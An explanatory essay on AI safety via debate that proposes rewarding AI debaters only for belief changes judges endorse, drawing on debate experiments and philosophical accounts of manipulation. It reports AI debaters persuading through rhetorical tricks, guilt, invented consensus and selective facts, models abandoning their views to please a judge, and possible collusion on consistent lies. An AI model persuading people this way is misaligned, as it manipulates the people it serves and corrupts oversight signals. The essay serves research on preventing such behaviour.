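# Endorsement of how one's mind was changed as a test separating persuasion from manipulation

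## The proposal and the debates it is meant for

The endorsement test is a proposed rule for training AI systems that argue in front of people. A system earns credit for changing someone's mind only if that person, after learning how the change came about, approves of having changed in that way. The rule is meant for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides which did better. The judge is the person whose belief the debaters try to change. Researchers often replace this person with an AI model, called a model judge, because models are cheap and fast.

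Debate grew out of a problem in supervising language models. Developers train these models partly on human ratings. People compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. A system that knows more than its raters can get high ratings for answers that merely look right. Debate adds a second, equally capable system to point out what the rater would miss.

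### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The model is trained by debating a copy of itself many times, and each win reinforces the moves that led to it.

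Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the two systems, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never has to survey everything there is to know about both places. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

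The hope rests on one claim, central to Irving and colleagues' paper, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and a person can supervise systems far more capable than themselves. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

They also give a mathematical reason for optimism. The judge H is modeled as a fast algorithm that reads a question q and some statements and answers yes or no. If one system makes one statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1". These make up the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1". Each further round extends this alternation of "there is" and "for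 every". When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that includes playing turn-limited Go perfectly. But the theorem lets its user choose H to fit the problem, so that H always rules correctly on the last small step, whereas human judges of a moral question already have views of their own.

In the paper's modest experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

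### Why moral questions are harder

Those digits had been labelled in advance, so the experimenters knew that the honest side deserved to win. Irving and colleagues saw that the result might not carry over. They wrote that one could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where it is unclear whether any argument will move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and conceded that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to start from and two systems with a shared interest could agree on a consistent pair of lies.

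Suppose a judge moves from no to yes on a contested moral question, such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. There is no answer key for this question. Philosophers disagree about whether it has a right answer, and those who think it does cannot produce a list of verdicts that the others would accept as a check. The only available training signals are the judge's verdict and how far the judge moved, and a debater can earn a reward for either by any method that works.

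Rhetoric that has nothing to do with the merits can sway judges even when an opponent is there to object. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then had one side's speeches rewritten to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using padding, technical jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (the pull of whatever information comes first). They did this equally often for both sides, and 369 people judged one debate each. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This figure applies to rhetoric selected for its effect, since the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one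 of six model judges and pushed none the other way. Because the culprits were known, the researchers could tell that the shift had nothing to do with guilt. The same padding and jargon would presumably also shift verdicts in the debate about the dying patient, but there is no known answer there to show that the shift was an error.

Some researchers already train models to persuade. *ToMAP* (2025) trains persuader models with a main reward for persuasive effect and other terms that keep the text well structured, concise and free of repetition. A model could earn that reward with a sound argument or with a concise, well-structured appeal to guilt. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a more fine-grained method, which probes a simulated listener's inner belief during a conversation and turns the readings into rewards. These methods matter because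 AI systems can already persuade people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that in laboratory studies they are often at least as good as non-experts at changing views. It adds that manipulation is hard to detect in practice, which makes it hard to prevent through training.

### Two experiments with strong prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on debate with human judges who already held firm opinions about COVID-19. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The experiment used 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. A judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for and against the claim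 over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. Afterwards the judge gave a new verdict and confidence rating, with a written justification. For comparison, the same judges also took part in consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and is right half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
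|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% correct | 61.4% → 60.0% correct |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate left both groups more accurate, though among sceptical judges its lead over consultancy was small enough to be chance. The consultancy results matter most for the endorsement test. When the consultant was right and the judge initially disagreed, 74.7% of judges changed their minds. When the consultant was wrong and the judge was initially right, about half still changed their minds. These changes of mind look much the same from the outside, and Rahman and colleagues could tell the good ones from the bad only because they had the experts' labels.

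Two language models rated the transcripts for persuasion strategies and found that the AI debaters relied mainly on conflicting evidence and rarely used rapport, empathy or storytelling. This is reassuring about what the debaters said, but it doesn't show what changed anyone's mind. The debaters also hadn't been trained to persuade this kind of judge, so the finding is weak evidence of how models rewarded for persuasion would argue.

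The other experiment used questions with no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked four language models for their view on each. They counted the answer a model gave most often over five runs as its "belief". They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145. They then told each model that its judge would be a character written to disagree with it (for example, a vindictive judge for a model that put duty above retribution) and let the model choose which side to defend. The actual judge, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, played no character and had instructions to stay objective.

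The models often abandoned their own answer for the side the fictional judge would like, but they seldom switched when no character was described. They won more often when defending the position they had favoured beforehand, which Carro and colleagues read as support for the claim that lying is harder. The judge also favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing when that debater could see the first one's statement before replying.

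Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without being told who had written them or what the writer believed. It rated the arguments that went against the writer's own belief as clearer and more relevant, whereas the debate results favored arguments that matched the writer's belief. On a factual question, one could ask which measure tracks the truth, but these debates are not about factual questions, so nothing can settle which measure to trust.

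A model judge is also a doubtful substitute for a person. In the 2025 experiment, the judge picked the same side of a dilemma in about 85% of simultaneous debates, whoever was arguing, and the researchers suspected that its prior beliefs were the reason. The same group later compared human and model judges on factual questions about science and technology. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for model judges were mixed, with GPT-5.2 rising from 84.9% to 90.4% and the small open model Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

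Neither of the 2025 experiments measured whether judges approved of how the debate had influenced them. Rahman and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs before and after the debate and collected justifications, but a justification gives reasons for the verdict, and a judge can write a good one without ever learning that a misleading citation persuaded them. Carro and colleagues had no human judges and recorded the judge's choice only after the debate, so their data do not show whether the judge's mind changed.

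### The test, step by step

The endorsement test fills that gap by counting a change in belief in a debater's favour only if the judge endorses the change. The test proceeds as follows.

1. The judge records their agreement with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Two AI systems debate the claim in front of the judge.
3. The judge records their agreement again. The difference between the two figures is the belief change.
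4. The judge receives an explanation of the influence, an account of what changed their mind and how it worked.
5. The judge says whether they endorse the influence, meaning that they approve of having had their mind changed in that way.
6. The debater earns a reward for belief change that the judge endorsed, and none for belief change that the judge did not.

The rule is meant to distinguish rational persuasion, which changes a mind by giving reasons and evidence the person can weigh, from manipulation, which roughly means bypassing or misusing the person's reasoning. It is attractive because it uses the judge's approval in place of the right answer to the moral question, which nobody needs to know. The rule therefore depends heavily on steps 4 and 5, since an inaccurate explanation or an unreliable answer would corrupt the reward as much as a wrong label would.

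No published work appears to have trained debaters this way. The endorsement test is a proposal, and researchers have tested its parts only separately, usually for other purposes. Recording belief before and after a debate is routine. The closest work to the explanation step is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interface that names an AI adviser's manipulative tactics and hidden aims during the conversation. In a study of 488 people, those who saw these disclosures shifted 78% less towards the adviser's hidden goal. That interface warns people while they are being influenced, whereas the test explains the influence after the judge's mind has changed. Liu and colleagues came closest to step 5. After the verdict, they asked judges whether they had noticed bias in the debate and how much it had affected their decision, but not whether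 they minded.

The reward step has a longer record, though with rewards based on something other than endorsement. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model to persuade a model judge. The trained model beat the version it started from in 82.5% of debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one debater solves a mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and a model judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The ruling is the training reward, which suits mathematics because "correct" has a settled meaning there.

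### An invented example

In a hypothetical debate over the claim that grown children owe their parents care, the judge rates their own agreement with the claim at 40 before the debate and 70 after it. The belief change is therefore 30 points in favour of the debater who defended the claim.

Two passages in that debater's speeches stood out. In one, the debater pointed to an inconsistency between two of the judge's views. The judge had said that people owe something to anyone who made large sacrifices for them, but also that children owe their parents nothing, whatever the parents gave up. In the other, the debater asked when the judge had last called their mother, dwelt on how she must spend her evenings, and added that thoughtful people all agree on this question.

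A reward for belief change alone would count all 30 points, and training would reinforce both passages equally. Under the endorsement test, the judge would first read an account of what each passage did and then say whether they approve of having their mind changed that way. The two recorded figures don't help in writing that account, because the inconsistency may have moved the judge to 70 by itself, or the judge may have stayed at 40 until the debater brought up their mother.

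## Which kinds of influence the test should catch

Checking whether an endorsement test works requires an account of manipulation that does not itself depend on what judges endorse. Philosophers have proposed several, all of them disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) surveys the dispute. Some philosophers treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, some as trickery and some as pressure. Others combine these or look to the manipulator's attitude, and a sizeable minority think that no definition will ever fit.

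Critics mostly test a proposed definition of manipulation against cases, looking for obvious manipulation that it leaves out or innocent influence that it includes. Two passages from the invented debate about parents are useful for this. One was about the judge's inconsistent views, and the other asked about their mother and added that thoughtful people all agree.

### Bypassing reason

On the simplest account, manipulation changes what people think or do without involving their deliberation. The example that best supports this account is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a "Drink Coke" message too brief to notice makes the audience buy one. Real subliminal advertising probably never worked that way, but if it had, few people would hesitate to call it manipulation. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of influence, which works on motives that the target is not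 conscious of having.

If manipulation has to bypass deliberation altogether, the test catches too little. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure all leave the target deliberating. So does the passage about the mother, because the judge understood the question, remembered the last phone call and drew a conclusion about themselves. Neither passage would count as manipulation, and almost nothing else a debater could say would either.

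A looser definition could cover any non-rational influence on deliberation. It would then include the passage about the mother, but also graphic smoking warnings that give smokers no new information, and even appeals to the Golden Rule, in which people imagine having done to them what they are about to do to others. Moral argument could hardly go on without such appeals. A defender could plausibly reply that fitting emotions are part of reason, but would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

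### Gorin's election case

Some manipulation works only if the target reasons. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes Jones, a presidential candidate who cannot win without religious conservatives. He therefore quotes Scripture whenever he argues for his platform, although he doubts that God exists or that Scripture is true. The voters infer that Jones is like them. They want a president like them, so they now have what looks like a reason to vote for him, and some do.

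Every step in the voters' reasoning uses capacities that Gorin counts as rational, such as drawing inferences, weighing options against one's values and acting on the result. Jones relies on these capacities, since he would leave out the Bible verse if he thought the voters could not get from it to a reason for supporting him. He still plausibly manipulated them, so manipulation does not have to bypass reason.

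A defender can retreat to the view that manipulation either bypasses reason or subverts it. Gorin goes through several meanings of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each:

- **Stirring up a state of mind that stops reason from working.** Officials do this when they frighten the public into accepting a security law. But a doctor can put a patient off a treatment by saying, truthfully, that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive. The doctor stirs up nothing and merely uses a bias that was already there.
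- **Keeping people from acting on their own beliefs and values.** This covers the doctor but misses James, who stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques. Jacques is convinced that life without God is not worth living. James brings him the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself, and he does.
- **Keeping people from doing what they really have reason to do, whatever they believe.** Against this, Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time and meanwhile earns your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. This person then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You had good reasons for everything you came to believe, and Gorin thinks it was manipulation all the same.

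The last case is less convincing than Jones. One could say the plan was manipulative but the advice was simply good. If Gorin is right, though, even pointing out the judge's inconsistency could be manipulation, since the debater did it for the effect. An endorsement test would probably still not flag that passage, and it is hard to see what the judge would lose, because the inconsistency was real and the judge knew from the start that both debaters were trying to win.

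An endorsement test could catch Jones, who hid from voters that he doubts the Bible verses he quotes. Most of those voters would object if they learned this, but the explanation of how their minds were changed would have to include it. An explanation could accurately say that he quoted the Bible, that they took him for a believer, and that they prefer believers, yet omit the doubt that undermines their reasoning.

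### Hidden influence

The voters' ignorance suggests another account, that manipulation is influence its target does not see. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes an early version, by the political theorist Alan Ware, with four conditions. First, the manipulator changes the target's values or choices, or the reasons behind them. Second, the manipulator does this by limiting or "structuring" the target's alternatives, for instance by withholding information. Third, the target does not know or understand how this affects their choices. Fourth, a moral agent in the manipulator's position would normally bear responsibility for the results.

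Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation more tightly, as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. "Covertly" means that the targets are not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it if they tried. The definition works best for influences that exploit cognitive biases. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level changes what people eat without their noticing, and they think this plausibly counts as manipulation, though perhaps of a justified kind. A nutrition label does not count. Susser and colleagues write that when we find out we have been manipulated, "we feel played". An endorsement test tries to bring about that discovery by explaining the influence to the judge.

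But plenty of manipulation happens in full view. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels. Mike doesn't hide what he wants or how he is trying to get it. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide these things either, and the nagging often works.

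Susser and colleagues reply that they suspect people who guilt-trip openly are usually trying to do it covertly and failing. They argue that once targets know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. This fits some cases, but Mike is not trying and failing to be covert, and Janice can take his tactic fully into account and still feel too guilty to go. Greenspan (2003), in *The Problem with Manipulation*, describes a visibly agitated colleague who always asks for your approval right before your class. Eventually you catch on and start refusing. Greenspan thinks you still have a complaint, because the colleague put a distraction into your deliberations, even though you had the self-control to dismiss it.

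Klenk adds an objection that does not depend on anyone's reaction to cases. If manipulation must stay hidden, a salesman's ploy stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it. Whether he manipulated would then depend on the buyer's alertness, or on luck, when it ought to depend on what he did. The endorsement test has a similar problem, because two judges could read the same passage and explanation and only one of them reward the debater. That would be absurd in a definition of manipulation, but a training signal can tolerate some disagreement between judges as long as it does not consistently favor the wrong passages.

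On the hidden-influence account, the inconsistency passage is not manipulative, because the judge could see everything it did. The influence of the question about the mother is hardly hidden either. The remark about thoughtful people is the most likely to count as manipulation. The judge heard it but may not have noticed its influence, and Susser and colleagues list this bandwagon effect among the biases that manipulators exploit.

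### Trickery

If openness does not excuse Mike, perhaps the fault lies in what he got Janice to feel. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it fixes on something that matters little to the choice. The standard example is Iago, who talks Othello into a murderous jealousy of his innocent wife. Unlike accounts based on bypassing or hiding, this definition can separate acceptable emotional appeals from manipulative ones. By this definition, frightening people about texting while driving is fine because it is dangerous, but frightening them about harmless immigrants is manipulation.

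The account also covers manipulation by true statements. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, compares two shops. One has a sign announcing a 3% surcharge for credit cards. The owner next door advertises the same price difference as a discount for cash, expecting most people to conclude, wrongly, that this shop is cheaper. Both signs are accurate. A speaker can also mislead people by giving them more accurate detail than they can follow. According to Cohen, deception gives a person's judgment false information, whereas this kind of manipulation interferes with how the judgment works. A rule that AI debaters may say only true things would permit all of these tactics.

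Accounts of manipulation differ on whose standard decides that a mental state is faulty. Noggle's early version used the manipulator's own ideals, so a manipulator is someone who tries to make others fall short of what the manipulator thinks is right. By that standard, Mike in Barnhill's story does not manipulate Janice, because he believes she ought to feel extremely guilty. The philosopher Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which Mike can be manipulating Janice even if his belief is sincere. Noggle's early version is even harder to apply to an AI debater, which argues for the side it has to defend and may hold no ideals about what the judge should feel.

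The objective version is also hard to apply in a moral debate. Guilt about the mother is fitting if the judge has neglected a duty to her, but whether grown children have such duties is what the debate is about. On the trickery account, nobody can fully classify this passage without an answer key, which moral debates lack. The remark about thoughtful people is easier to classify because it is false. An endorsement test leaves the matter to the judge, who has just moved from 40 to 70 and may find the guilt more deserved than they would have an hour earlier.

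The political theorist Keith Dowding looks at the persuader's honesty rather than the target's state of mind. In Noggle's summary, persuasion is free of manipulation if persuaders offer the reasons that convinced them, feel the emotions they try to arouse, and want to reach the truth or an agreement together. AI debaters that argue assigned sides and compete to win fail these conditions by design. This doesn't show that they manipulate, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding manipulation. But no one can appeal to the debaters' sincerity to show that a debate is free of manipulation.

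In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives counterexamples to the whole approach. A husband tells his wife to eat what he cooked or he will hurt himself. A politician who does not care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. A cafeteria manager arranges the food so that pupils will eat well. Klenk thinks all three manipulate, though none is trying to produce a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. The politician is the most debatable case. Voters who care about the environment got good arguments about it, and if they have a complaint, it is that they cannot count on the politician afterwards.

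### Pressure

The husband's threat better fits the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. In a well-known example, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is best, but takes it because refusing would be awkward. Rational persuasion would have put no pressure on the patient, while coercion would have made refusal overwhelmingly difficult.

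Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail all fit the pressure account. Iago and the shop sign do not, since neither makes refusing unpleasant. These exceptions refute the account only if it is meant to explain all manipulation, and most philosophers who write about pressure say it is just one way to manipulate. Noggle has since tried to explain pressure and trickery together. In his 2025 "Mistake Account", trickery leads people into faulty states of mind, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgment. It is unclear whether pressure always works that way.

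The account is about actions and does not fit beliefs well. The doctor's patient took the drug without being convinced. Similarly, a judge who feels like a bad son or daughter for disagreeing might write down 70 while still believing 40. The endorsement test records what the judge reports, so it would show a 30-point change even though the judge's belief had stayed the same. When asked afterwards, the judge might well say that they disliked the pressure, but they might also approve of it to avoid feeling the same discomfort again.

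### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk himself defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons for doing so. Someone who mentions real reasons is still manipulating if they would have used the same method had it shown the person none.

The best argument for this account is that it covers a wide range of cases. Mike makes Janice feel guilty because guilt will keep her at home. The cafeteria manager puts salad at eye level because that gets pupils to eat it. The insincere environmentalist uses good arguments because they win votes. The account counts all three as manipulation because each person chose a method for its effectiveness, whether the influence was hidden or open, true or false, kindly meant or not.

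That range also makes the account hard to use. People who dress up for an interview choose their clothes for the effect, without asking whether a good suit is evidence of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example against the view that all non-rational influence is manipulation, and it seems to count against the carelessness account too. Klenk accepts some of these consequences, including that parents often manipulate small children and lovers often manipulate each other, and that much of this is harmless. But identical texts can also differ in whether they count as manipulation on this account. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits need not be manipulating anyone. Yet if the same marketer would have put up a misleading poster had it sold more, the accurate one seems to count as manipulation.

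A debater rewarded in training only for changing judges' beliefs is much like that marketer. Training reinforces whatever changes their minds, whether or not it gives them a reason. Both passages in the running example therefore count as manipulation, which doesn't help us decide which one to reward.

Klenk's account is more useful for judging the training method. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever produces more of some behavior. The algorithm may settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them, though it seems to have no intentions. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates only in a loose sense, and some trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care. On Klenk's view, a lack of concern for reasons is enough for manipulation. A working endorsement test would reduce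 that lack of concern. If judges refused to endorse passages that gave them no reasons, training would remove those passages, and the trained debater would have argued differently if its method had shown the judge no reasons. Klenk might answer that such a debater still uses reasons only as a means to approval.

### Strudler's condition

A condition in Alan Strudler's *Deception Unraveled* (2005) comes closer to an endorsement test than any of these accounts. Under this condition, manipulation occurs if a chain of events changes a person's behavior "only because the person is unaware of that chain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). Strudler calls the condition sufficient but not exhaustive, so some manipulation may not meet it. The condition is about behavior, but it can easily be extended to belief.

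Susser and colleagues ask whether the target was aware of the influence, while Strudler's condition depends on what would have happened if the target had been aware of it. Many influences go unnoticed but would do no harm if people noticed them. For example, a judge may not realize that short sentences helped them follow an argument, and learning this would not make the argument worse.

To apply the condition, one imagines telling the judge the whole chain and asks whether the influence would still have worked. An endorsement test comes close to doing this in practice, because the judge responds to an explanation that describes the chain. Describing the chain for the inconsistency passage would not weaken its influence, because it only repeats the argument that the judge held two views, the views conflicted, and the judge gave one up. The remark about thoughtful people would stop working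 once the judge knew that the debater had made up the claim that moved them. Some judges would dismiss the guilt raised by the question about the mother once they saw its purpose, but others would still feel it. For the second group, the condition does not settle whether the passage was manipulation.

Noggle quotes a definition by the political scientist James Fishkin that sounds even more like an endorsement test. Fishkin counts a message as manipulative if it is meant to change people's views in a way they would not accept if they thought about it under good conditions. But his wording does not say that they must learn how the message worked. Strudler treats people's ignorance of how the influence works as decisive, and explaining the influence to them should remove that ignorance.

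People can still approve of an influence that worked only because they did not know about it. Greenspan mentions a teacher who gets students interested in a field by feigning uncritical enthusiasm and keeping quiet about its problems. This may work only because the students do not know, in which case it meets Strudler's condition, yet years later they may be glad the teacher did it. Greenspan considers the suggestion that manipulation is justified only when the target would endorse the process as well as the result. On that view, endorsement separates justified from unjustified manipulation, and the teacher's trick is still manipulation even if every student approves.

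The timing also differs. Strudler's condition concerns a person who knows about the chain while it is operating, whereas the judge learns about it only after forming the new belief.

### Where the accounts and the test disagree

Five versions of the debate about parents bring out the differences.

- **Hidden bias:** the debater casually mentions the number 90 just before the judge rates their agreement, and the number pulls the rating up.
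- **Open guilt trip:** the debater tells the judge outright that they should be ashamed to say no.
- **Selective true facts:** the debater cites accurate surveys of parents who want their children's care and leaves out equally good surveys of parents who would rather pay for help.
- **Vivid but apt story:** the debater describes one old man's winter without visitors, in detail, and his case is typical.
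- **Trusted testimony:** the debater quotes a reliable doctor on what living alone does to old people, and the judge takes the doctor's word for it.

The carelessness column assumes a debater that was rewarded in training only for changing beliefs. The last column contains predictions, since nobody has run the test on cases like these.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness | Would judges endorse it? |
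|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bias | Yes, if it must bypass only conscious reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Open guilt trip | No | No | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Selective true facts | No | Yes, if the judge could not easily find the gap | Yes, if the overall picture is false | No | Yes | Not if the explanation mentions the gap |
| Vivid but apt story | Only on the loose definition | No | No | No | Yes | Probably |
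| Trusted testimony | No | No | No | No | Yes | Probably |

Endorsement cannot settle these disagreements, because it is the test being evaluated. The best available check is to compare the test's results with verdicts that people on most sides of the dispute share, such as that Mike manipulated Janice and that a graphic smoking warning manipulates nobody. Barnhill has argued that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem, and this approach is useful here too.

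By this check, the open guilt trip counts against the hidden-influence account and the strict bypassing account. Neither counts it as manipulation, yet a judge who doesn't endorse it has a real reason to refuse. The vivid story counts against the loose bypassing account, which would have debaters give up appeals that moral argument needs. The story and the testimony together count against using carelessness to score passages. The judge got a true picture and a reliable source, and has no reason to object to either, whatever else the debater would have been willing to use. The pressure account misses the hidden bias and the selective facts, but this is a flaw only if the account is supposed to explain all manipulation.

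Other disagreements would count against the test. If judges approve of the selective facts because nobody told them about the missing surveys, the accounts that call this manipulation are right and the test has failed. The test also fails if a judge approves of the guilt trip because they still feel guilty, or learns about the number 90 and doesn't mind because they like the view they now hold. The last judge may be sincere, and may even be exercising their own autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous. But the number had nothing to do with what children owe their parents, and rewarding the debater for mentioning it would teach the debater to do it again.

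The test can also be too strict, because people do not always like to hear that they took someone else's word for something. A judge might refuse to endorse the doctor's testimony out of pride, and the debater would lose its reward for citing a reliable source. In moral debates, some of this reluctance is reasonable. A judge can accept a doctor's word about loneliness and still want to work out for themselves what they owe their father. But if judges also refused to endorse the doctor's testimony, debaters would learn to avoid good evidence from experts.

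## What exactly the judge is asked to endorse

The endorsement test requires the judge to say, after reading the explanation of the influence, whether they approve of how they came to hold their new belief. This is a question about what the debater did. Whether the judge still holds the belief is a separate question, about the claim under debate. People easily answer one question when asked the other, especially when they like the view they now hold.

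### Four judges of the same debate

Suppose four people judge the invented debate about whether grown children owe their parents care. Each starts at 40, ends at 70 and then reads an accurate explanation.

- **Ruth** changed her mind because of the inconsistency between two of her views. She stays at 70 and is glad that the debater pointed it out.
- **Omar** changed his mind because of the question about his mother. On the way home he thinks of a reason that the debater never gave: it would be unfair for people who expect care in their own old age to refuse it to the generation before. He stays at 70 for that reason, and he resents the guilt.
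- **Lena** also changed her mind because of the inconsistency, but after thinking it over she removes it the other way. She decides that sacrifices nobody asked for create no debts, and she drops to 30. She still thinks the argument was fair.
- **Piotr** changed his mind because of the remark that thoughtful people all agree. He learns that the debater made it up, returns to 40 and feels cheated.

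| Judge | Keeps the new belief? | Approves of the influence? | Reward if keeping the belief counts | Reward if approval counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Piotr | No | No | No | No |

The choice of question matters for Omar and Lena, but not for Ruth and Piotr. Rewarding beliefs that last would reward the debater for making Omar feel guilty, although his belief now rests on a reason he found himself. It would give no reward for the argument that Lena found fair. Over many debates, training would lead debaters to rely more on guilt and less on arguments that leave people free to draw their own conclusions.

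Omar might never have thought about fairness if the debater had not upset him, but most people whom the question upsets will simply stay upset, and the debater's words are the same for all of them.

The two answers can also differ outside debates. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), the philosopher John Christman remarks that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his "crotchety old teacher" used on him.

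### Christman's three conditions

Christman was writing about autonomy, or self-government. Philosophers who study it want to know when a person's desires are really that person's own. A coherent set of desires that the person is happy with does not settle the matter, because brainwashers could produce one. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman therefore looked at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

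1. the person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to that process, or would not have resisted it had they attended to it;
2. this lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have come about, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

For minimal rationality, Christman mainly requires that the person's beliefs contain no manifest inconsistencies. He does not require objectively good reasons for the desire, because autonomy would then no longer depend on what the person actually thinks and decides. In his later work, the factors that inhibit reflection include intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that leaves little room for raising questions.

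If the conditions apply to beliefs as well as desires, Ruth meets them easily. She could see how the argument was changing her mind, and she let it. She is also closer to minimal rationality than she was before the debate, because the debater showed her an inconsistency and she removed it.

Omar is harder to classify. He did not resist while the debater dwelt on his mother's evenings, but he was thinking about her, not about how the question was affecting him. So the first condition depends on whether he would have resisted if he had noticed. His resentment after reading the explanation suggests that he would have.

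Christman conceded in 1993 that such hypothetical conditions are notoriously problematic, since irrelevant accidents could affect what someone would have done. A review of his later work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that requiring only hypothetical reflection is too weak, because someone who never examined their life could count as fully autonomous as long as they would have been content with it if they had. The endorsement test avoids much of this trouble because the judge actually learns about the process and responds to it. But the judge responds too late to resist the process, and accidents such as tiredness can still affect the response.

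Approving also requires more than not resisting. Judges who learn that short sentences helped them follow an argument will not mind, but few would say they approve of having their minds changed by short sentences. A test that requires approval may therefore withhold rewards for techniques nobody would complain about.

### Mele's objection

Alfred Mele objected that a desire can develop in an acceptable way and later become one the person can't get rid of. Weimer (2009) retells his example in *Beyond History*. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict in order to experience certain phenomena directly. She succeeds, then realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. She rationally judges it best to get rid of the desire, but she can't. Alice approved of the whole process that produced the desire, so it passes Christman's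 test, yet she plainly no longer governs it.

Mele concluded that developing a desire autonomously differs from possessing it autonomously. He proposed that to possess a desire autonomously during any period, a person must either be able to shed it or not rationally judge it best to do so. In a later book he required less, counting a desire as compelled only if it arose in a way that bypassed the person's control over their own mental life and the person is now practically unable to shed it. Weimer points out that this weaker condition no longer rules out Alice's desire as autonomous, since nothing bypassed her control.

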